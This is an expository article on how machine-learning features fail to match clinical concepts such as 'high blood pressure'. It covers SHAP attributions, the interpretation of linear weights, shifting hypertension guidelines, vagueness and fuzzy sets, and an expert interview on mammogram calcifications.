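# The mismatch between machine-learning features and domain concepts such as "high blood pressure"

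## How a model's features differ from an expert's terms

A machine-learning model in medicine computes with measurements, while the doctors who use it reason mostly with named conditions and rough grades such as "high" or "severe". This difference matters for explainable machine learning, which tries to make how models work understandable to people, because an explanation in the model's quantities may mean little to the expert who has to act on it.

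A program that predicts heart attacks might represent a patient as a row of numbers: age 61, systolic blood pressure 138 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), total cholesterol 240 milligrams per decilitre. (Systolic pressure is the pressure in the arteries while the heart pumps.) The patient's doctor might describe him as a man in his sixties with high blood pressure and raised cholesterol. Nobody could recover the exact numbers from that description, and writing it from the numbers requires a decision about where "high" begins.

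A *model* is a rule that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients and that turns a patient's data into a prediction. A *feature* is a quantity that the model takes as input or computes internally, such as systolic pressure. "High blood pressure" is a *domain concept*, a category or property that experts in a field use in their reasoning. Features and domain concepts can also differ in *granularity*, or how finely they divide their subject. For example, systolic pressures of 138 and 139 are different values in the patient's data, but a doctor calls both "high".

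The most common explanations of a single prediction are stated in terms of the model's features. *Feature attribution* gives each feature a score for how much it moved the prediction. The usual method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) lists sepsis detection, readmission risk and cancer diagnosis among SHAP's clinical uses. Suppose the heart model calculates a percentage risk by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding the products and subtracting a constant, and that its average prediction is 12%. For a model of this form, assuming the features vary independently, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

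| Feature | Patient | Average | Weight | SHAP score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 61 | 55 | 0.5 | +3.0 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 138 | 128 | 0.2 | +2.0 |
| Cholesterol (mg/dL) | 240 | 200 | 0.03 | +1.2 |

The scores add up to 6.2, which takes the average of 12% to this patient's predicted risk of 18.2%.

Most models are less simple, because the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a different model might predict 12% on average, 13% for people with this man's blood pressure, 15% for people his age and 20% for people who match him on both. If blood pressure is added first, it accounts for 1 percentage point and age for 7. If age is added first, it accounts for 3 points and blood pressure for 5. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives 3 points to blood pressure and 5 to age.

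A score of this kind always depends on a comparison. If the average pressure in the table were 145, as it might be in a hospital clinic, the same reading of 138 would get a score of −1.4. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods, conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and warn against reading attributions as causal effects. The +2.0 in the table does not mean that a drug that lowers the man's pressure by 10 mmHg will reduce his risk by 2 points.

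### Four kinds of mismatch

A model can fail to match domain knowledge in concepts, terminology, level of granularity or modality, according to *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020).

Their blood-pressure example illustrates granularity. A doctor is sure that high blood pressure matters for the heart, they say, but much less sure what number counts as "high". Professional bodies have set different thresholds. The same problem occurs in text. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) describes attribution methods that score a clinical report word by word and so miss "admit for observation", a phrase that means something to a clinician only as a whole.

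A model may contain nothing that corresponds to an expert's category. For example, software can highlight the pixels of a scan that most influenced a neural network's output, but a radiologist thinks in terms of tumours, and the highlighting doesn't describe what a tumour is. Kovalerchuk and colleagues argue that if she cannot match the highlighted area to a tumour, it explains nothing to her.

A model's feature and an expert's term may refer to the same concept and differ only in name. Hospital databases store diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases, so a list of a model's most important inputs may contain "I10" where a doctor would say hypertension. *xMICD* (2026), a paper on how to represent these codes, notes that even a linear regression is hard to interpret if its inputs lack a clear meaning.

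Modality is the form that information takes, such as free text, a table, a formula or a picture. A nurse's note may mention that a patient looks grey and frightened, but a model that takes only a table of laboratory values has no column for that observation. The four kinds of mismatch overlap. The highlighted scan, for instance, also involves a mismatch of modality if the radiologist wants a reason in words.

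### Explainable and explained

An expert may still reject a model whose features match the terms of the domain, so Kovalerchuk and colleagues distinguish explainable models from explained ones. A model is *explainable* if it uses only domain terms, so that an expert understands what it means and how to apply it to new cases. It is *explained* once the expert also accepts it, based on both evidence of its accuracy and domain knowledge from beyond the dataset. Their example is a rule that assigns a case to class 1 if one quantity is above 5, another is below 7 and a third is above 10. An expert who knows what the three quantities mean can follow this rule and find it accurate on new data, yet have no idea why it should work. They note that Kepler's laws of planetary motion also came before the theory that accounts for them.

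In medicine the standard example is asthma. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recounts, that a risk model had learned to rate asthma patients as less likely to suffer complications. A doctor understands that statement at once and has good reason to reject it, since hospitals treat asthma patients aggressively and the model had taken the effect of the care for an effect of the disease. Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, make this sort of rejection into a criterion: if a human refutes a machine's explanation, then the explanation was intelligible to that human. (The converse does not hold, since people also understand things that they have no wish to refute.)

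Kovalerchuk and colleagues call an explanation that contains terms foreign to the domain a *quasi-explanation*. Their examples of such terms are distances, weights and hidden layers (the intermediate stages of a neural network). A quasi-explanation may satisfy a data scientist, but a doctor has no medical grounds to refute a weight of 0.4 in a hidden layer. Kovalerchuk and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how many foreign terms an explanation can contain and still be useful, and what should count as an explanation in a field that has little theory or whose experts disagree.

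SHAP explanations are only partly in medical terms. "Systolic pressure" is a medical term, but "+2.0 points relative to the average prediction" is not. Clinicians have given researchers mixed views on this point. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors from intensive care and emergency medicine, who said that before acting on a prediction they try to understand it and then to rationalise it. These two steps are close to the distinction between explainable and explained. But the same doctors asked for feature importance, because a list of the features behind a prediction lets them compare it with their own judgement. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists rated SHAP summary plots for a heart-risk model 4.5 out of 5. They gave 3.1 to LIME, a method that fits a small linear model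 around one prediction, and one comment was that it was too technical for routine use. The doctors were rating clarity and usefulness, so the ratings don't show whether they read the plots correctly.

### The trouble with weighted sums

Kovalerchuk and colleagues argue that a linear model, such as the heart model above, is interpretable only if its weighted sum means something. Textbooks often present linear models as the easy case for interpretation because anybody can do the arithmetic. The sum can be meaningful if every feature measures the same property, like a temperature at successive hours. But medical data mix blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature, and medical language has no term for the sum of a blood pressure and a temperature. Even a shared unit doesn't guarantee a meaningful sum. Systolic pressure and diastolic pressure (the pressure between beats) are both measured in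 mmHg, but it is unclear what a weighted sum of the two would mean.

A feature with twice the weight of another is not necessarily twice as important, because weights depend on the units of measurement. Suppose a model classifies objects by multiplying their length in decimetres by 0.5 and their mass in kilograms by 1 (the figures are illustrative). Mass looks more important. If length is given in metres instead, its weight must rise to 5 to keep the predictions the same, and length looks more important, though the objects and their classes haven't changed. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023) give a medical example in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*. Their imaginary model diagnoses cancer when 0.3 times the tumour's size in square millimetres, plus 0.4 times a measure of its shape, plus 0.5 times its percentage growth is more than 10. If size is given in square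 centimetres, the 0.3 becomes 30. They ask whether anyone would have surgery on the basis of such a sum, even if it were 100% accurate on the available data.

A weighted sum of unlike measurements can have a meaning, because each weight has its own unit. In the heart model, the 0.2 is in percentage points of risk per mmHg, so every product is in percentage points of risk and so is the total, which doctors understand. The claim that such sums have no meaning does hold for a bare score like the tumour sum, whose threshold of 10 has no unit. Hospitals already combine unlike measurements in early warning scores, which add up points for heart rate, temperature and other signs, and Tonekaboni and colleagues count such tools among those that nobody regards as opaque. Unlike a raw weighted sum, though, these scores sort each measurement into bands before adding the points.

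Statisticians answer the argument about weights with *standardisation*. They multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, a measure of how widely the values spread, and the units cancel. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, starts from the same complaint as Kovalerchuk. In a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height, the weight is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1549 in miles. He recommends using two standard deviations, so that each weight reflects the difference between a low value and a high one and is comparable to the weight of a yes-or-no feature. Standardising can change the ranking of features considerably. In a wage model in scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, union membership seems to matter most until the weights are on a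 common scale, and then age, experience and education do. SHAP scores are also unaffected by a change of units, because the weight grows in the same proportion as the distance from the average shrinks. The argument from units, taken alone, therefore does not count against SHAP, although Huber and colleagues extend their criticism of linear models to SHAP.

Standardised weights do not depend on a feature's units, but they do depend on its spread in the sample. In the University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients*, the data scientist Jacob Goldstein-Greenwood simulated two populations in which one more unit of a feature raises the outcome by exactly 2. The feature's standard deviation was 5 in one population and 9 in the other, so the standardised weights come out near 10 and 18, and an analyst would report a difference that does not exist. He also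 cites two real studies of cholesterol and heart disease, one with subjects aged 40 to 59 and the other with most subjects between 60 and 75. Cholesterol varies with age, so its spread is unlikely to be the same in both, which makes standardised weights harder to compare across the studies than raw ones. Gelman concedes this, and also that standardising does not resolve questions of causation. Correlation between features can also make weights unstable. When scikit-learn's developers refitted the wage model on different portions of the data, the weights of age and experience traded signs, because the two rise together and the model cannot separate their effects.

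Rescaling features also cannot show whether a difference matters to an expert. A standard deviation of blood pressure describes the people in the sample, but a doctor wants to know how many mmHg should worry her. The 2020 chapter proposes replacing the straight boundary of a linear model with a staircase and turning each step into a rule, such as "if the length and mass each lie within given limits, the object belongs to class 1." A linear model may need many such rules, but each new case needs only one. To compare features, a domain expert then sets an "insensitivity unit" for each, roughly the smallest difference worth noticing. A step 10 m long and 50 kg high spans 5 units by 10 if the units are 2 m and 5 kg, but 5 by 2 if they are 2 m and 25 kg, which reverses the ranking of the features by the model's sensitivity to them. The ranking still depends on a choice of scale, but the choice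 is now made by someone who knows the subject and can defend it.

Kovalerchuk's later work uses rules of this form. *Explainable Mixed Data Representation and Lossless Visualization Toolkit for Knowledge Discovery* (2022) combines different kinds of features only with a logical "and", never with arithmetic, in blocks that set limits on each feature separately. A drawback is that some cases fall outside every block. In *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025) classify these cases by their nearest neighbours in the data. This method uses distances, which the 2020 chapter had listed among the terms foreign to a domain.

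That chapter's argument about mismatch and quasi-explanation is conceptual, based on definitions and constructed examples. Kovalerchuk and colleagues also report case studies, including one in which a classifier reached 97.22% accuracy on breast-cancer data, but that figure measures how well the classifier predicts, not how a doctor interprets it. Definitions and constructed examples cannot show how often a mismatch stops doctors from using a model, or whether a rule with limits would serve them better than a weighted sum. Answering those questions requires actual models, data and clinicians, which the following nine cases supply.

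## What counts as high blood pressure

Doctors have changed the threshold for high blood pressure several times, and American and European cardiologists currently use different ones. "High" is a *vague term*, meaning that it has borderline cases where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A systolic pressure of 180 mmHg is high and a pressure of 110 is not, but doctors can reasonably disagree about 138. In *The management of high blood pressure in general practice*, Hart (1975) thought the medical name, "hypertension", was falsely exact, because "the definition of high blood pressure depends on the definition of high".

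### A disease or the top of a range

The essay *Hypertension is a genetic condition* describes a dispute in the 1950s between two British physicians, Robert Platt and George Pickering, over whether hypertension was a distinct disease. Platt held that it was, caused by single genetic mutations with large effects. Pickering held that hundreds of genetic variations and circumstances each move a person's blood pressure a little. In his view, doctors had merely given a name to the people at the upper end of a range, much as they might name the tallest tenth of the population.

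If some people have a disease that greatly raises their blood pressure and the rest do not, a graph of how many people have each pressure might show two humps, and the dip between them would be a natural place for a threshold. If Pickering was right, the graph should have one hump and no natural threshold. By the time Hart wrote, the surveys supported Pickering's view. Pressures formed a continuous range, mortality rose with pressure along the whole of it, and neither showed a natural break. Pickering's team had already concluded in 1954 that essential hypertension, the kind with no known cause, was "a purely arbitrary segregation" of people with higher pressures. The epidemiologist William Miall, who surveyed Welsh communities, had come to accept Pickering's view by 1959, according to the history *Harnessing the Power of Difference*.

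A blood pressure distribution with a single hump can still contain two groups. Two bell-shaped groups of equal width merge into one hump if their averages are less than two standard deviations apart. For example, with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, a healthy group averaging 125 and a diseased group averaging 150 would form one hump. Hart reports that by 1967 Platt had given up the single-gene theory but still suspected that the smooth curve combined overlapping groups with different risks at the same pressure. Hart thought this possible, but he had patients to treat and nobody had a way to tell such groups apart.

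Because there is no natural break between normal and high blood pressure, doctors needed some other basis for choosing a threshold. In 1971, J. G. Evans and the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose proposed defining hypertension as the level of blood pressure above which investigation and treatment do more good than harm. *Blood Pressure and Control of Cardiovascular Risk* (2022) describes this as perhaps the definition that has lasted best.

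A threshold of this kind depends on the available drugs and trial results as well as on the risk. Hart's essay gives an example. A 1961 life-insurance study had found that men with a diastolic pressure of 90 at age 45 lost three years of expected life. But nobody had convincing evidence that treating them reduced deaths, and the widely used thiazide drugs could bring on diabetes. Hart therefore set his threshold for treatment higher. He used Pickering's thresholds, which were the diastolic pressures at which untreated patients died at more than twice the expected rate, with separate numbers for men and women and for two age groups. On that definition, about 4% of people aged 20 to 64 needed investigation and probably treatment. Hart expected the definition to change as treatments improved.

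Over the two decades or so before 2003, doctors lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 160/100 to 140/90. (The first number is systolic pressure and the second is diastolic.) In 2003 an American committee's report, JNC 7, added a category of "pre-hypertension" for pressures from 120/80 to 139/89. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) lowered the threshold for hypertension to 130/80. The definition of low blood pressure has changed too.

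### One patient under three definitions

In 2025 the ACC/AHA replaced their 2017 guideline with the *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025). The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) confirms that the categories did not change. PCRonline's *A review of the 2024 ESC Guidelines on elevated blood pressure* sets out the current European definitions, which come from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). The table applies each definition to a patient whose pressure is 138/86.

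| Guideline | Below hypertension | Hypertension | Patient at 138/86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JNC 7 (US, 2003) | Pre-hypertension: 120/80 to 139/89 | 140/90 and above | Pre-hypertension |
| ACC/AHA (US, 2017 and 2025) | Normal: under 120 and under 80. Elevated: 120–129 and under 80 | Stage 1: 130–139 or 80–89. Stage 2: at least 140 or at least 90 | Stage 1 hypertension |
| ESC (Europe, 2024) | Non-elevated: under 120 and under 70. Elevated: 120–139 or 70–89 | At least 140 or at least 90 | Elevated blood pressure |

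The patient has hypertension under the American definition but not under the European one. The two definitions also differ on what counts as "elevated" pressure. A woman at 118/74 has normal pressure under the American definition and elevated pressure under the European one, because the European category begins at a diastolic pressure of 70. Experts here disagree with each other about terminology, whereas Kovalerchuk and colleagues treat it as something on which a model and its experts may differ.

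Both guidelines also use two numbers, systolic and diastolic pressure. In the US, a patient whose two pressures fall in different categories belongs to the higher one, so 138/86 is stage 1 hypertension and 138/92 is stage 2. A model that takes only systolic pressure as a feature lacks the information to apply either definition.

Neither committee claims to have found a natural boundary. Jones and colleagues write that they based the categories on a "pragmatic interpretation" of the risk and of the benefits shown in trials. They report that risk begins to rise at systolic pressures as low as 90 mmHg and roughly doubles with every additional 20 mmHg, which works out to about 3.5% per mmHg. An increase from 138 to 139 therefore raises the risk by the same proportion as an increase from 139 to 140, but only the second moves the patient into another category. The European committee changed the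 subject in its guideline's title from "arterial hypertension" to "elevated blood pressure and hypertension" because, as one of its chairs explains in the European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC clinical practice guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure*, the risk is continuous rather than binary.

The decision to prescribe a drug depends only partly on the categories. Jones and colleagues recommend medication for everyone whose average is 140/90 or more. From 130/80, they recommend it at once for people who have cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease, or whose predicted ten-year risk is at least 7.5%. Other people in that range first spend three to six months on diet, exercise and similar measures, and start medication if their pressure has not come down. Whether the man at 138/86 is prescribed medication at once therefore depends on facts other than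 his blood pressure. This is close to what Evans and Rose had in mind, since treatment is more likely to do more good than harm in a patient at higher risk.

### Fourteen per cent of American adults

Under the 2017 guideline, tens of millions more Americans were classified as having hypertension. Muntner and colleagues applied the old and new definitions to the same 9,623 participants in a national health survey from 2011 to 2014, weighting the results to represent the US adult population. The American College of Cardiology's *Impact of 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline* (2018) reports that 31.9% of adults had hypertension under JNC 7 (95% confidence interval 30.1–33.7%) and 45.6% under the 2017 guideline (43.6–47.6%).

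The share of adults for whom the guidelines recommended medication changed much less, rising from 34.3% to 36.2%. Under JNC 7, more people qualified for medication than had hypertension, which was possible because the report set a lower treatment threshold for high-risk patients. Under the 2017 guideline, 9.4% of adults had hypertension but were not advised to take medication. Treating "has hypertension" as equivalent to "needs medication" would therefore misclassify different groups of people under the two guidelines.

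The effect was larger in other countries. *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes* estimates that prevalence would rise from 30.4% to 49.2% in Korea, and *Insight into blood pressure targets for universal coverage of hypertension services* reports that it would rise from 29.9% to 53.7% in Iran. Among Iranians aged 25 to 34, it would more than quadruple, from 7.3% to 30.7%. Many young adults have pressures in the 130s, so lowering the threshold slightly adds many of them.

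These figures matter for machine learning because hospital records store diagnoses as well as measurements. Suppose a team trains a model on records from 2012 to 2022 with "hypertension" as a yes-or-no feature. If the hospital's doctors adopted the new guideline of November 2017, patients with the same blood pressure could be labelled differently in the first and second halves of the data. A model trained on the readings themselves avoids this problem and keeps the information lost by cutting a measurement into categories, but its explanations are in mmHg rather than in terms of hypertension.

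### One reading or several

A diagnosis of hypertension is a claim about a patient's usual blood pressure, and one reading is weak evidence for it. Hart cites a study that recorded the arterial pressure of 22 people continuously for 24 hours as they went about their day. Their systolic pressure often varied by as much as 45 mmHg, which is more than the gap between "normal" and "stage 2". Jones and colleagues consider a single reading inadequate for clinical decisions. They advise doctors to average at least two readings on each of at least two occasions, and to confirm a suspected diagnosis with measurements outside the clinic.

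The input to a predictive model is often one number from one visit, which may differ from the patient's usual blood pressure. Suppose a patient's usual systolic pressure is 134 mmHg and single readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. A single reading will be 140 or more about 23% of the time. The average of four independent readings has a standard deviation of 4 mmHg and will be 140 or more only about 7% of the time. Real readings from the same morning are not independent, so averaging them helps somewhat less. The American prevalence figures also have this weakness, because Muntner and colleagues averaged three readings from a single examination.

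The threshold also depends on where blood pressure is measured. Jones and colleagues treat 135/85 at home as equivalent to 140/90 in a clinic, though they warn that the evidence comes mainly from observational studies outside the US. By that conversion, a systolic reading of 137 meets the European threshold for hypertension if taken at home but not if taken in a clinic. If both kinds of reading go into a single column called "systolic pressure", the model cannot distinguish them.

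Treatment creates a further gap between the reading and the diagnosis. If tablets have lowered a patient's pressure to 118/76, her doctor still considers her hypertensive, and American prevalence statistics include her. The doctor has good reason to keep the diagnosis, since Jones and colleagues report that people with hypertension whose treated pressure is below 120/80 have twice the cardiovascular risk of people without hypertension whose untreated pressure is that low. The domain concept therefore includes information about the patient's past that the feature lacks. No threshold could recover the diagnosis from a reading of 118, and vagueness does not cause this part of the mismatch.

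### The sorites argument

Vagueness causes a problem of its own, which philosophers know as the *sorites* argument, from the Greek word for a heap. Tradition credits it to Eubulides of Miletus, who asked at what point a heap of sand stops being a heap if somebody removes one grain at a time. For blood pressure it runs as follows:

1. A systolic pressure of 180 mmHg is high.
2. If a pressure is high, then a pressure 1 mmHg lower is also high.
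3. Therefore, after 90 applications of the second statement, a pressure of 90 mmHg is high.

The conclusion is absurd, but the premises are hard to reject. A difference of 1 mmHg is smaller than the measurement error, and no doctor thinks it could turn a healthy pressure into an unhealthy one. A committee can block the argument for the word "hypertension" by setting a cutoff. In Europe, the second statement is false at 140 because 140 counts as hypertension and 139 does not. But the cutoff does not explain why the second statement seemed true, and doctors still use "high" in conversation without consulting a guideline.

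*Epistemicists*, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, believe that "high" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. The second statement is false at that boundary, so the argument fails, and every pressure is either high or not high. Critics find it incredible that the habits of English speakers could set the boundary at 137 rather than 136. Williamson replies that we should expect not to know where it is. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere, so anyone who named the right number would be right only by luck and would not know it. The threshold of Evans and Rose is similar in that there may be a pressure at which treatment with a given drug starts to do more good than harm in a given group of patients, even if nobody knows what it is. But trials can narrow the range in which that pressure lies, which they cannot do for Williamson's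 boundary.

*Supervaluationists* hold that the meaning of "high" is unsettled and can be made exact in many acceptable ways. Suppose that any threshold from 121 to 160 is acceptable. A statement is true if it holds under every acceptable threshold, false if it fails under every one, and otherwise neither. "170 is high" is true. "138 is high" is neither true nor false, because it holds for thresholds up to 138 and fails for higher ones. The second statement of the sorites is false, because under each threshold it fails at some step. Oddly, it is then true that some number is the lowest high pressure, although no particular number can truly be said to be the lowest. The American and European definitions fit this account well, as two acceptable thresholds. They agree that 150/95 is hypertension and that 125/75 is not, but disagree about 138/86.

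Degree theorists say that "138 is high" is partly true. To explain where the sorites paradox goes wrong, they need numerical degrees of truth, which they usually take from fuzzy set theory.

### Fuzzy sets

An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at Berkeley, proposed *fuzzy sets*, to which things can belong in part. A *membership function* gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a value belongs. The following function for "high" is invented for illustration, and no guideline contains it. For a systolic pressure of *x* mmHg,

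- high(*x*) = 0 if *x* is 120 or less;
- high(*x*) = (*x* − 120) / 40 if *x* is between 120 and 160;
- high(*x*) = 1 if *x* is 160 or more.

For the patient at 138, the degree is 18/40, or 0.45. It is 0.25 at the American threshold of 130 and 0.5 at the European threshold of 140. A degree of 0.45 is not a 45% probability, because the doctor may be certain that the pressure is 138 and still be unsure whether to call it high.

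With this function, the sorites argument weakens gradually. Each step down of 1 mmHg between 160 and 120 lowers the degree by 0.025. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, which degree theorists often use, an "if–then" statement has a degree of truth equal to 1 minus any drop in truth from its first half to its second. Each step of the argument is therefore true to degree 0.975, which is why it is persuasive. But over 40 steps the losses add up to 1, so the claim that the pressure is high has degree 0 at 120.

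The standard complaint against this logic is that it allows contradictions to be partly true. Under Zadeh's rules, the degree of "not high" is 1 minus the degree of "high", and the degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees. For the patient at 138, "high" has a degree of 0.45 and "not high" has a degree of 0.55, so "his pressure is high and not high" has a degree of 0.45. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that a contradiction should be false even in borderline cases, as it is for supervaluationists. A degree theorist can answer that people do describe such a patient's pressure as both high and not high.

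Zadeh was mainly interested in how people reason with such words, and in 1975 he introduced the *linguistic variable*, a variable whose values are words instead of numbers. For blood pressure, the values might be "low", "normal", "high" and "very high". Each word has a membership function over the underlying scale in mmHg, and Zadeh gave rules for building new words from old ones. "Very", for example, squares the degree, so the pressure of 138 is "very high" to degree 0.45², or about 0.20. This is directly relevant to the mismatch in granularity because each term is explicitly linked to the feature, and a reader can follow the link in both directions.

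The words can then be used in rules, such as "if blood pressure is high and cholesterol is high, then the risk to the heart is raised". In this example, the degree of "high cholesterol" rises from 0 at 200 mg/dL to 1 at 250 (also an invented function). The man with a pressure of 138 and a cholesterol of 240 has high blood pressure to degree 0.45 and high cholesterol to degree 0.8. The rule uses the smaller degree, so his risk is raised to degree 0.45. An ordinary rule with a blood pressure threshold of 140 would not apply to him. His cholesterol could fall to 223 without affecting the result, because its degree would still be above 0.45. In a weighted sum, any change in cholesterol would affect the result. Some fuzzy systems multiply the two degrees instead of taking the smaller, which gives 0.36.

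Klaus-Peter Adlassnig and colleagues in Vienna used this approach in CADIAG-II, a diagnosis program for internal medicine developed from the early 1980s. The program converted findings and laboratory results into degrees for terms that doctors use, such as a raised level of some substance in the blood. Each link between a symptom and a disease had two numbers, which came from medical experts and patient records: how often the symptom occurs in people with the disease, and how strongly the symptom confirms the disease. Suppose a patient has one symptom to degree 0.45 that confirms a disease with strength 0.7, and another to degree 1 that confirms it with strength 0.3. The program takes the smaller number in each pair, 0.45 and 0.3, and then the larger of those two, so it suggests the disease to degree 0.45. A doctor can trace this suggestion back to a named symptom, but the meaning of the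 0.45 is less clear, because the program compares a degree of vagueness with a strength of evidence as though they were the same kind of quantity.

### Are 120 and 160 any less arbitrary than 140?

One objection to fuzzy sets is that the function replaces one arbitrary number with two, 120 and 160, and adds an arbitrary straight line between them. The degree for 138 depends on these choices. It is 0.70 if the line runs from 110 to 150, and 0.20 if the line runs from 130 to 170. The function also has two sharp boundaries. It makes 160 completely high and 159 not quite, though no doctor could say where "completely high" begins. Philosophers call this problem *higher-order vagueness*. Zadeh's response was to allow the degrees themselves to be fuzzy, so that 138 might be high to a degree between 0.35 and 0.55, but the same objection applies to those limits.

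Defenders of fuzzy sets usually concede that the endpoints are a choice, but argue that this choice does less damage than the choice of a threshold. When the Americans lowered their threshold by 10 mmHg, a patient at 138 went from not having hypertension to having it. Moving both ends of the fuzzy function by 10 mmHg changes no patient's degree by more than 0.25. A reading error of 2 mmHg changes the degree by at most 0.05, whereas with a threshold the same error either leaves the diagnosis unchanged or reverses it. The philosopher Nicholas Smith makes a related concession. He holds that usage leaves several membership functions equally acceptable, and that none of them is the correct one.

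Defenders can also replace the guess with a measurement. If 100 doctors each say whether they would call a systolic pressure of 138 high, and 45 say yes, then 0.45 describes how that group uses the word. The endpoints become the pressures at which the doctors stop disagreeing. The poll makes the function an empirical claim that other people can test. However, a different group of doctors might give a different curve, and an American group would probably have given a different one before 2017.

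The objection has more force when somebody has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug. If she treats every patient whose pressure is high to degree 0.5 or more, she treats exactly those at 140 or more, as she would with an ordinary threshold. Similarly, if she acts whenever the conclusion of the rule about blood pressure and cholesterol reaches 0.4, she acts on every patient with a pressure of at least 136 and a cholesterol of at least 220, and an ordinary rule with those two thresholds would select the same people. Degrees are more useful when she has to rank patients, for instance to decide whom to see first. A threshold of 140 puts patients at 121 and 139 in the same group, but the membership function gives them degrees of 0.025 and 0.475. The membership function doesn't distinguish between patients above 160, however, so for patients at 165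 and 210, who are both high to degree 1, the pressure in mmHg is more informative than the word "high".

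## The radiologist's "large" and the data's "more than 30"

The chapter that named the four kinds of mismatch also describes a remedy, which its lead author had tried on mammograms in the 1990s. Researchers build one model from an expert's own words and another from patient data, and the expert then compares the two. Kovalerchuk and colleagues write that this "resolved" the mismatch.

The study concerned calcifications, specks of calcium that look white on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Most are harmless, but some patterns can be a sign of cancer. The expert was James Ruiz, a radiologist at Woman's Hospital in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, who co-wrote most of the papers.

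### An interview about 2,048 cases

Ruiz judged calcifications by 11 features. Three describe their amount: the number per square centimetre, the volume they occupy and the total number. Five describe their appearance: irregularity of shape, density, and how much the calcifications vary in shape, size and density. The last three are whether they follow a milk duct, how they compare with the previous examination, and whether there are associated findings. In the interview each feature had only two values, so the total number was either "large" or not. This gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, too many to ask a radiologist about one by one.

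Kovalerchuk, Triantaphyllou and colleagues (1996), in *Interactive Learning of Monotone Boolean Functions*, shortened the interview by assuming that a further suspicious finding never makes a case less suspicious. A *Boolean function* turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. If a case is a row of 0s and 1s, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and f(x) = 1 means "suspicious", then f is *monotone* if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every feature i. A "yes" for one case is therefore also the answer for every case that has the same findings and more, and a "no" is also the answer for every case that has only some of them. The researchers explained the assumption to Ruiz, who was comfortable with it.

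For example, three features describe the amount, and they form eight combinations. The researchers needed four questions to find out which of the eight Ruiz would count as a suspicious amount.

| Number per cm² | Volume | Total number | Suspicious amount? | How they knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not large | large | not large | Yes | Ruiz's first answer |
| large | large | not large | Yes | follows from the first |
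| not large | large | large | Yes | follows from the first |
| large | large | large | Yes | follows from the first |
| large | not large | not large | No | Ruiz's second answer |
| not large | not large | not large | No | follows from the second |
| large | not large | large | Yes | Ruiz's third answer |
| not large | not large | large | No | Ruiz's fourth answer |

The amount is suspicious, then, if the volume is large or if the number per square centimetre and the total are both large.

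The researchers would have needed more questions if the answers had been less convenient. The mathematician G. Hansel proved in 1966 that the worst case for n features is C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1) questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. That is 6 questions for three features and 924 for eleven. All 924 would be necessary if, for example, a radiologist called a case suspicious whenever at least six of the 11 findings were present. The researchers would have to ask about every case with exactly five or six findings, because they couldn't infer those answers from any others, and there are 462 cases of each kind.

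Monotonicity alone could therefore have left Ruiz with hundreds of questions. Grouping the features eliminated most of them. Ruiz said the three features of amount could be combined into a single yes-or-no judgement, and the five features of appearance into another. With the three remaining features, that made five judgements at the top level. Without monotonicity, the grouped interview would have needed only 32 + 32 + 8 = 72 questions. Monotonicity reduced these to 13 + 12 + 4 = 29.

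The researchers asked whether a case was highly suspicious for malignancy and whether it needed a biopsy or short-term follow-up. The two decisions together took 42 questions and no more than an hour. They could have asked only 36 if they had used the fact that every highly suspicious case also needs a biopsy.

Both shortcuts are assumptions about how Ruiz thinks. Grouping means that once the volume is large, the diagnosis doesn't depend on whether the other two amounts are also large. Monotonicity is easier to defend, and Kovalerchuk, Triantaphyllou and colleagues (2000), in *The Reliability Issue of Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, argue that it is natural in this field. It would fail for blood pressure, since very low pressure is dangerous too. The 1996 paper claims monotonicity for blood pressure only "within certain intervals".

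### What the radiologist's answers implied

The interview produced a formula that covers all 2,048 combinations. A case is highly suspicious if any of these conditions holds:

- both the amount and the appearance are suspicious;
- the calcifications follow a duct;
- there are associated findings, together with a suspicious amount, a suspicious appearance or a suspicious change since the previous examination.

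The appearance is suspicious if the shapes are markedly irregular or varied, or if density, variation in density and variation in size are all marked.

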